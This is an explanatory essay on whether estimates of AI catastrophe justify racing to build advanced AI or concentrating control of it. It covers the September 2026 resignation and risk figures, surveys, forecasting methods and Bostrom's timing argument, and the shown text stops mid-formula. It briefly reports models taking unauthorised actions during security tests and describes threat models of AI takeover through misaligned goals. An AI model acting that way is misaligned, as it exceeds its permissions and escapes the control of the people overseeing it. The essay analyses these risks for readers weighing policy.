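# Whether estimates of catastrophic risk can justify racing to build advanced AI and concentrating control of it

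## The numbers, the race and the arguments built on them

Many people who build or study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think it could cause a catastrophe, possibly one that kills everyone, and several of the best known put the chance at ten percent or more. Some conclude that development should stop, at least for a time. Others accept much the same estimate but conclude that careful developers should build the technology quickly, before careless ones do, or that a few trusted organisations should keep the most capable systems to themselves. Whether such an estimate justifies racing or tight control depends on how well anyone can estimate the probability of something that has never happened, what the benefits are worth, how rivals behave, and who has the right to expose other people to danger without asking them.

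### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. In a thread on X, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduced almost in full, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. According to Coxon, his colleagues at Anthropic understood the stakes but thought that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this a gamble that no private company should launch and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

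The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend) at Anthropic. Less than an hour and a half later, going by the time stamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. In a second post he called the risk from present models low. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until they far exceed human ability. In an earlier essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he had also judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but worried about later ones. Anthropic declined to comment, according to International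 Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. In August the company had rated the danger from its models as low, with less confidence than before.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told journalists about a new model significantly more powerful than Astra, its strongest released model. OpenAI had begun training it on 28 August. Both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions during security tests, but both were reportedly still working on stronger models. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) described an industry moving at full speed while its leaders all but pleaded for regulation or a worldwide pause.

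Sceptics suspected a sales pitch, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon, at least, had little to gain from one. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his equity in Anthropic would have vested. That is evidence that he was sincere, but it has no bearing on whether the estimate is right.

### Terms

A *risk estimate* is a stated probability that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. An *existential catastrophe* is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but machines rule them forever. Because existential catastrophe includes extinction, a consistent forecaster must give it at least as high a probability as extinction.

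*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people at almost all intellectual work, and *superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds them. In practice, the term AGI is imprecise. GZERO Media points out that OpenAI has tried to claim AGI although nobody fully agrees on the criteria, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has dismissed the expression as an "irrelevant marketing term". Forecasts that count from "when AGI arrives" therefore have an imprecise starting point.

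*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. New Humanist traces the fear of superintelligence to misalignment and instrumental convergence, the idea that more resources and fewer obstacles will help a system achieve any aim, and that people can be both a resource and an obstacle. On this account, a sufficiently capable system can be deadly without malice because its aim leaves out human beings.

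*Acceleration* means making advanced AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would, as when a government speeds up the building of data centres. *Racing* means accelerating to arrive before a rival, with less caution as a result, as when a company cuts its safety tests short because a competitor is about to release a model. *Concentrated control* means that a few people, firms or states decide how the most capable AI is built and used. Control can be concentrated without a race, since a single world agency could develop AI slowly, and a race can happen without concentrated control if a hundred firms compete.

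### What the leaders' numbers refer to

Journalists soon reported Hubinger's figure alongside older ones. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) presented it as a position that the most influential people in the field had echoed for years, naming Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Their statements differ more than that suggests, and Hinton's view alone has been reported in several versions. Common Dreams' *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations* reported what he told BBC radio in December 2024, and International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reported what he told BBC television in the week Coxon resigned. One Fortune article quoted a broadcast interview in which he spoke of AI taking control, and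 another summarised his view of what might follow superintelligence. The widest range for Musk appears in a list of such figures in Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026).

| Who | Figure | Event | Period or condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | Hindustan Times |
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | human extinction | next three decades | Common Dreams |
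| Hinton, broadcast interview | 10–20% | AI systems take over | no period | Fortune |
| Hinton, as summarised | 10–20% | AI wipes out humans | after superintelligence exists | Fortune |
| Hinton, as summarised | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | 30 years, without strong regulation | New Humanist |
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | a decade | International Business Times |
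| Musk, according to Hinton | 10–20% | AI systems take over | no period | Fortune |
| Musk, as listed | 10–30% | human extinction | no period | Shendruk |
| Amodei | 10–25% | AI goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation | no period | New Humanist |

Amodei's estimate covers the broadest range of outcomes. A war, a dictatorship or an economic collapse could be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation and still leave survivors who rebuild, so his 25 percent is compatible with a much smaller chance of extinction. A takeover falls somewhere between such a catastrophe and extinction, because machines in control might or might not keep people alive.

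The period an estimate covers matters as much. If the danger were the same every year, Hinton's radio estimate of 10 to 20 percent over thirty years would equal roughly 3.5 to 7 percent per decade, and Hubinger's 10 percent per decade would equal 27 percent over thirty years. Hardly anyone in this debate thinks the danger is spread so evenly (most expect it to be concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence), but the calculation shows that two people who both say "ten percent" can mean very different levels of risk. It also means that Hinton's remark of September 2026 was much gloomier than his radio estimate, unless he was only choosing not to dispute someone else's number. He also said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it."

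Some estimates are conditional. To get the overall risk from a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction once superintelligence exists, we must multiply it by the chance that superintelligence is developed. Anyone who gives that even odds within the decade should halve the figure, to between 5 and 10 percent, before comparing it with Hubinger's, though this ignores extinction caused by less capable systems. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also state their view conditionally. In *The Problem*, they expect an unprecedented catastrophe *if* anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. The New Humanist version of Hinton's estimate has a different kind of condition, that governments fail to regulate strongly, which people can choose to change. A forecast of that kind covers one course of action and does not estimate the risk under others.

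Even when an estimate specifies a clear event and period, reports of it can quickly change its details. Hubinger wrote "more than" ten percent and "the next decade", which runs to 2036. The summary at the top of L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) moved the event into "this decade", Shendruk wrote "by 2030", and GZERO Media rounded the figure to around ten percent.

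Estimates also vary more widely than these names suggest. Shendruk's list puts Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, at more than 95 percent, while New Humanist reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the same generation as Hinton, considers the danger lower than that of an asteroid strike. Surveys of researchers have tended to give figures nearer 5 percent. Shendruk regards all such figures as hunches expressed as percentages, and Hinton called his own a "wild guess".

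### The argument for speed

Someone who puts the risk near zero can favour fast development on ordinary grounds, and needs no special argument for it. The harder case is the person who accepts a substantial risk and wants to go faster anyway. Laid out in steps, the reasoning is this:

1. Advanced AI has a probability *p*, say 10 percent, of causing an existential catastrophe.
2. If the catastrophe does not happen, the benefits are large enough to be worth a risk of that size.
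3. Holding back has a serious cost, for at least one of two reasons: (a) people go without those benefits in the meantime, and some of them die; (b) a less careful rival builds the technology anyway.
4. Going faster does not raise *p* by enough to cancel what it gains, and may even lower it.
5. Those who would go faster are entitled to accept the risk on behalf of everyone exposed to it.
6. Therefore they should go faster.

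The benefits in the second step are cured diseases, longer lives, cleaner energy and an end to scarcity. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread alarm about AI, now stresses these benefits too. He told New Humanist that any path to a really great future must eventually pass through superintelligence. If he is right, never building it would forfeit much of what humanity could become, but that does not mean it has to be built soon.

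On the third step, the harm done by delay and the fear of a rival are separate reasons, although people often conflate them. Delay would lead to deaths even if there were only one AI developer. Fear of a rival is no longer a reason to race once the rival reliably stops, and until then it is a reason to stay ahead, which may not require moving as fast as possible. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, made this fear central to the explanation he posted in a personal capacity shortly after Coxon's. He wrote that developers carry on despite the risk partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing others who would abuse the technology or build it less safely. Between states the reasoning is cruder. GZERO Media quotes President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as an accurate summary of his administration's approach to AI development, which is to press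 ahead without serious regulation in order to beat China.

The fourth step needs a claim about how safety research proceeds. According to Nolan, both OpenAI and Anthropic hope that stronger models will work out how to make later ones safe, in which case slowing down would also slow the cure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had just expressed that idea in a blog post. In the same post he called racing towards self-improving AI risky and favoured slowing the pace, so a person can hold part of the fourth step without accepting the conclusion. (Amodei, too, called for a slower pace within days of the resignation.)

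Coxon's objection applies mainly to the fifth step. He wrote that a private company's internal Slack chat is no place to launch such a gamble. That objection would hold even if the company's probabilities were correct.

### The argument for control by a few

A second line of reasoning starts from the same estimate and ends in concentrated control:

1. Advanced AI has a probability *p* of causing an existential catastrophe.
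2. The more independent parties can build, run or alter the most capable systems, the likelier it is that one of them does something disastrous, and one is enough.
3. Some small group is careful and well-meaning enough to hold the technology, and would stay so once it held it.
4. Putting control in that group's hands creates no new danger as large as the one it removes.
5. Therefore a few custodians should control the most capable AI.

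GZERO Media touches on the second step when it suggests that China's open-source models might be riskier than others because they have no kill switch. The custodians' own statements make the third step harder to defend. New Humanist says AI leaders tend to trust their own future superintelligence to save humanity while being certain that a rival's would destroy it. Its example is Musk, who in 2016 accused Google DeepMind of a philosophy of "one mind to rule the world" and now maintains that his own company is fit to build such a system. If several developers each accept the third step with themselves as the custodian, they will race one another for that role, and an argument for concentrating control becomes an argument for speed. Coxon's description of Anthropic fits this pattern.

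People who otherwise have little in common doubt the fourth step. Some of the people Common Dreams quotes or describes fear authoritarian rule by whoever controls the machines more than they fear the machines themselves. One of them, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, denies that superintelligence is coming at all. The L.A. Times reports a suspicion that the biggest companies advertise the danger to attract regulation that would keep new competitors out.

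### One estimate, opposite conclusions

Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton, who puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent, when he demanded a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, Common Dreams reports. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, gives a similar figure, but according to Coxon the prevailing conclusion there is that the company must build advanced AI first. Both sides could be reasoning correctly, as some hypothetical figures show.

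Suppose that the risk is 10 percent if a careful developer builds superintelligence first, 20 percent if a careless one does, and zero if nobody builds it. The careful developer can press on, or it can stop and work for a general halt. Call the probability that such a halt would hold *h*. If it fails, the careless rival gets there first, so stopping carries a risk of

(1 − *h*) × 20%.

The risk from stopping is less than 10 percent whenever *h*, the chance that the halt holds, is above one half. Someone who puts that chance at 80 percent gets a risk of 4 percent from stopping and demands a halt. Someone who puts it at 20 percent gets a risk of 16 percent and favors racing. Both accept the 10 percent figure and disagree only about how likely the rival is to stop.

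Changing other assumptions changes the answer just as easily. If haste raises the careful developer's own risk from 10 to 15 percent, a halt needs only a better than one-in-four chance of holding to be the safer choice. If the rival is no more dangerous than the careful developer, stopping is safer at any *h* above zero. The calculation also leaves out the people who would die waiting for AI's benefits, and counting their interests might shift the answer back towards haste. Nor does it address who may make the choice for everyone else.

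## How much weight a stated probability of catastrophe can bear

Both people in the last calculation took the 10 percent as given. AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so nobody can calculate such a figure from past cases, and every estimate in the debate is a judgement. Some people, such as Hubinger, just state their own. Surveys collect judgements from large numbers of researchers. Forecasting panels use smaller groups, whose members often explain their reasoning and revise their answers after reading other people's.

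### Surveys and forecasting panels

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the best-known survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the third round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some of them how likely it was that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this version of the question, and their median estimate was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent.

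AI Impacts has since replaced those figures with results from a fourth round, which it collected in December 2024 but published only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports 19,874 invitations, 2,052 replies and 1,580 respondents in the final analysis. The median answer to the same question had doubled to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. The question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction and has no deadline, so the new median does not confirm Hubinger's 10 percent for extinction within a decade.

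Only a tenth of the people invited replied, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the 2023 round gives several reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. About 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 percent. That makes it hard to blame the headline figure on activists, but it is slightly unsettling that people who had barely considered the matter gave the same typical answer as the whole sample.

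Language models give a similar estimate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10.0 percent, and nine in ten fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower spread than among human experts. The models presumably learned from text in which people discuss such estimates, so their agreement adds little evidence.

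Survey answers depend on how the question is worded and who responds. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date for a 50 percent chance that every occupation would be automated was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes such framing effects as a known weakness of expert surveys. It also warns that these surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Other audiences lean the opposite way. Before a Harvard event on AI risk began, people who had chosen to attend gave an average answer of about 50 percent to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question.

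The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to get more considered estimates. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of late 2022, AI experts and *superforecasters* (people with an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly in geopolitics) spent months trying to persuade one another. Few changed their minds. At the end, the experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent.

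A separate survey of the public showed that estimates of small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is phrased. The median answer was 5 percent under one phrasing and about one in fifteen million under another, which asked for odds. In a discussion below *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one of the organisers said the team was surprised by how much asking for odds changed the answers, but guessed that the effect was weaker among experts, who mostly had settled views.

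The Forecasting Research Institute's current project, described in *Introducing LEAP*, follows experts, superforecasters and the public for three years. Wording caused trouble even there, and the institute revised its report after a critic found an error involving the framing of one question. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg analysis, calls the project the best attempt available because it also checks the panel's shorter-term forecasts against events. On whether AI will kill everyone, the analysis still says first that nobody knows, and then "probably not".

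### The case against using the numbers in policy

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for existential risk from AI.

One way to estimate a probability is to reason from similar past events, as an insurer does when it prices a driver's policy from the accidents of comparable drivers. Statisticians call the set of similar events a *reference class*. For extinction by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it, which are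 the main uncertainties.

A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out how their frequency falls with size, even though they have never seen one wipe out a civilisation. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. With AI, the unknowns are technical progress and how people govern it, and nobody has a dependable model of either.

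The remaining reason to trust an estimate is the forecaster's track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why it cannot help much. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so G calls a one-in-a-million danger a one-in-a-hundred danger. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. If ε is G's floor, here 0.01, F's average lead under the logarithmic scoring rule is of the order of ε², which chance variation in the scores easily hides. Detecting that lead takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or about a hundred million. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it takes on the order of 1/ε⁶, or about a trillion.

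The argument works well against anyone who claims to know that the risk is 1 percent rather than one in a million, but less well against the estimates that dominate this debate. Suppose that G never goes below 10 percent. A tenth of all events have probabilities below that, and they happen about 5 percent of the time, although G gives them 10 percent. Anyone who checked how often G's "10 percent" events came true would usually notice the error within a few thousand forecasts. But a forecaster could pass that check on elections and wars and still be hopeless at forecasting superintelligence, so the lack of a reference class remains the more serious problem.

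Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so it is safer to choose the upper end of one's range.

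Their political argument would stand even if these biases cancelled out. A state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons that don't rely on controversial beliefs reasonable people can reject. Restricting *open weights* (model parameters that a developer publishes so that anyone can run and alter the model) would burden some firms and researchers heavily and others not at all. An official who imposed that burden because a panel put the chance of catastrophe at 3 percent would have to explain where that figure came from, but would be unable to do so.

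### The case for stating a number anyway

Defenders of forecasting reply that everyone who takes a position on AI is making a forecast, including those who call the danger negligible, and that forecasts stated in words are vague. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A reader cannot tell whether he means 2 percent or 40. Numbers can still leave some ambiguity. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15 percent.

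Stating probabilities as numbers also makes contradictions easier to see. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and says that after such an attack they would put the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in a thousand. Their estimate today must then be at least 1 percent of one in a thousand, which is one in a hundred thousand. If they have been saying one in a million, they must change at least one of the three estimates. Two people who strongly disagree about the chance of the final catastrophe can still write down the events they expect to come before it, and learn from whose predictions turn out to be right.

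Other dangers besides AI also lack an obvious reference class. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and at about 70 percent on 11 February 2022. The invasion began thirteen days later, after well-known publications had predicted it would not happen. On this view, a change in the crowd's estimate is valuable in itself, and forecasters who are repeatedly right about the pace of AI deserve more trust about its consequences.

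The Ukraine example gives only limited support to estimates of AI catastrophe, because forecasters could watch troops gather and events settled the question within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of nearer AI milestones, for which forecasters can build a track record. The two sides disagree over whether skill at forecasting those milestones carries over to forecasting catastrophe, and nobody yet has evidence that it does. AI Impacts makes a more modest case for its survey. It argues that every AI policy already relies on guesswork, and that knowing many researchers are uneasy at least refutes the claim that nobody in the field is. It does not want anyone to act on the exact figures.

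### Uncertainty cuts both ways

The weakest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is its conclusion. They tell governments not to restrict AI development, and add that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected in a comment that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend the claim in a later essay. In this one, they rely on the view that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom.

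That is a respectable rule for a liberal state, but it does not favour racing either. A government that subsidises data centres and waives safety tests to beat a rival is also spending public money and putting its citizens at risk based on a guess. The argument for racing depends on the benefits outweighing the risk, so it also depends on how large the risk is. If the 10 percent might really be 40, that argument is as doubtful as the argument for a halt would be if the 10 percent were really 0.01.

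How conflicting estimates are averaged can determine whether someone would build AI, and facts about AI don't settle which average to use. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1 percent and a group of concerned participants put it at 25 percent. The ordinary average is about 12.6 percent. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is about 1.6 percent. Someone with a *tolerable-risk threshold* of 5 percent believes, by their own moral standard, that building AI is worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is no higher than that. They would refuse to build it if they used the ordinary average but go ahead if they used the geometric mean.

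Not knowing how likely catastrophe is does give one reason for caution, because extinction would permanently remove the choice that waiting preserves. The strength of that reason depends on how likely we are to learn something while we wait, and it weakens if someone else uses the time to build a more dangerous system.

### Belief and plausibility

In that brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn proposes that we stop expressing all uncertainty as a single probability. He separates randomness, such as not knowing which side of a die will come up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is printed on the sides. He argues that uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance.

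Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Going by those sides, the chance of a star on the next roll is one in three. But you have evidence of a star on only one of the six sides, so your *Belief* in a star, in Lohn's technical sense, is 1/6. Only two sides are certainly blank, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6, and the gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance.

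Lohn represents each expert's view of an AI catastrophe as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the ordinary probability is C / (C + N). The sceptics and the concerned participants could then have the same Belief in catastrophe but very different probabilities. If the sceptics' values for [C, N, I] were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], their probability would be 0.1 percent. If the concerned participants' values were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], theirs would be 25 percent. The two groups would differ only over how strong the evidence against catastrophe is and how much they do not know. Lohn does not claim that the groups actually hold these views, but a single percentage from each cannot rule it out.

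He then combines two imaginary experts, one 15 percent confident of catastrophe and the other 20 percent. Suppose each assigns all of the remainder to safety and none to uncertainty, so their views are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. Their agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, their agreement on safety is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and their conflict is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29.

Yager's rule moves that conflict into ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Belief is 3 percent and Plausibility is 3 + 29 = 32 percent. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up what is left, so Belief becomes 0.03 / 0.71, or about 4.2 percent, and Plausibility equals Belief because no ignorance remains. The 4.2 percent is lower than either expert's figure because the rule treats the experts as independent sources of evidence that both mostly favor safety.

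If the experts' remaining 85 and 80 percent stood for ignorance instead, there would be no evidence of catastrophe only if both were ignorant, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. Belief in catastrophe would then be 32 percent. Lohn also works through a case in which the analyst considers both experts only 30 percent reliable.

| What the experts mean by the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
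|---|---|---|---|
| Certain there will be no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certain there will be no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certain, but only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certain, but only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Ignorant | either | 32% | 100% |

The same two statements, "15 percent" and "20 percent", can therefore produce a Belief from 3 to 32 percent. Lohn concedes that his methods can give strange and varied results and that experts would still be putting numbers on something unknowable. Both rules also assume that the experts are independent, but AI researchers read the same papers. For experts who share their evidence, he suggests a method closer to averaging, which gives a Belief of 5.2 percent when the experts are treated as 30 percent reliable.

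He advises officials to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. The news site Cybernews used similar everyday language when it polled 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 30 percent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible.

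Lohn expects that high Plausibility figures may push governments towards stronger action. But almost anything we know little about is highly plausible in his sense, including a disaster that follows from halting AI because a reckless developer ignores the halt. High Plausibility can be a reason to consider a danger, but an official choosing between two courses of action needs to compare them.

### The difference a choice makes

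Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor saw this problem. An official considering a policy needs to know what the policy would change. Suppose astronomers were certain to deflect any large asteroid. The chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme would still be a mistake, because the low figure depends on the programme.

The safety reason for waiting to build advanced AI is the risk of catastrophe if we hurry minus the risk if we wait. If the risk is 20 percent either way, waiting brings no gain in safety. If waiting lowers the risk from 20 percent to 10 percent, the gain is ten percentage points. Someone who thinks waiting would lower the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent has a stronger safety reason to wait than someone who is sure the risk is 90 percent either way.

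A single estimate does not even reveal which course is safer. Someone who is asked for the overall chance of catastrophe has to average over what the world might do:

overall risk = *q* × (risk if the world hurries) + (1 − *q*) × (risk if it waits),

where *q* is the chance that it hurries. Let *q* be one half. An overall risk of 15 percent is then compatible with 20 percent for hurrying and 10 for waiting, with 15 for both, and with 10 for hurrying and 20 for waiting, as someone might think who expects a delay to let a careless rival win. These people would give a survey the same answer and want opposite policies. Something like this may lie behind another result of the fourth AI Impacts survey. Although the median respondent put the risk at 10 percent, 34 percent were most hopeful about faster global development than at present, 34 percent about slower development and 29 percent about the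 current pace, Portfolio reports.

Judging how much a policy would reduce a risk takes two estimates, one with the policy and one without it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. How much he thinks a slowdown would reduce that risk depends on his estimate for a world with one.

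The closest thing to such a pair comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts anonymously rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if business went on as usual. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* adds that with cost-effective countermeasures, only five stayed above 10 percent, although all 24 stayed above 5 percent. The experts evidently think that precautions make a difference. But they counted a loss of more than 100 billion dollars as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than extinction. They also compared precautions with no precautions, so their estimates don't show whether a slower pace would have the same effect.

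The Forecasting Research Institute comes closer to addressing how pace affects risk when it asks for the risk under different scenarios of AI progress. But even a large gap in risk between fast and slow scenarios would not be the effect of choosing to go fast. In a world where AI advances quickly, the technical problems may have turned out to be easy, or governments may have already failed to agree on anything, and either could affect the danger by itself.

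People may know whether a choice would raise or lower the risk better than they know the level of risk. Someone who has no idea whether the danger is 2 percent or 20 percent may still be confident that another year of testing would cut it by a tenth. That is enough to prefer the extra year if waiting has no downside. If waiting would lose lives or money, the level matters, because a tenth of 2 percent is 0.2 percentage points and a tenth of 20 percent is 2 percentage points. A company that hurries every release also takes the risk repeatedly, so a difference that looks small for one model can add up over many.

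### Who gains from a high number

A company that calls its product potentially lethal is also advertising how powerful it is. Some suspect that developers do this to impress investors or attract rules that keep out competitors. A high estimate of the risk also helps anyone who argues that only a few careful firms should hold the technology. If the suspicion is right, what company employees say about the risk should carry less weight.

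In the thread that Zeteo reproduced, Coxon denied that the warnings were a "marketing stunt" and wrote that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research recorded with current and former staff of the large developers. In them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious because a laboratory pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda put the risk of extinction at at least 10 percent, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative.

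Companies also have reasons to give low estimates, since customers and regulators prefer safe products. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit reports in *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı* that Anthropic plans to warn prospective shareholders that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks". Such a warning is weak evidence of sincerity, because it may protect a company from later lawsuits, but it is unlikely to be an attempt to raise the share price.

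The best reply to the charge is that people outside the companies give similar figures, so commercial interest cannot be the whole explanation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 saw a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", and Hinton's estimates are in the same range. The median in the fourth AI Impacts survey was still 10 percent, although researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey drew on. But people outside the companies still lack a reference class for their estimates, and academics who have given their careers to AI may also be inclined to think it momentous.

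Outside experts also support only part of what the companies claim. Hinton's and Bengio's views make a high level of risk more credible. But the argument for racing depends on the further claim that the risk is lower if a particular company builds advanced AI first, and that company has the most to gain from people believing it.

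## Accepting the risk for the sake of people now alive

Suppose the estimates were reliable, and a careful developer could build superintelligence with a 10 percent risk of killing everyone. Whether that risk is too high depends partly on what happens to people if nobody builds it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who can have a dangerous operation now, wait for a better surgeon, or go untreated. Such a patient may reasonably accept a high chance of dying in surgery if success would bring many healthy years. Bostrom rejects the comparison to Russian roulette that opponents often make, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette goes on living, while about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and the rest of us will die within decades.

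In February 2026, the economics blog Marginal Revolution drew attention to Bostrom's working paper in a post titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. The paper startled people who knew Bostrom for his warnings about extinction, including the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom points out that Bostrom was no less worried about the danger than before. Bostrom had instead changed whose interests he counted. Much of his earlier work gave enormous weight to people who might live in the far future, but here he takes a *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves an analysis based on an *impersonal view*, which also counts the lives of possible future people, for another time. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation.

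### When launching lengthens life

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He estimates that without it, the average person would live 40 more years, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. He assumes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

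If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

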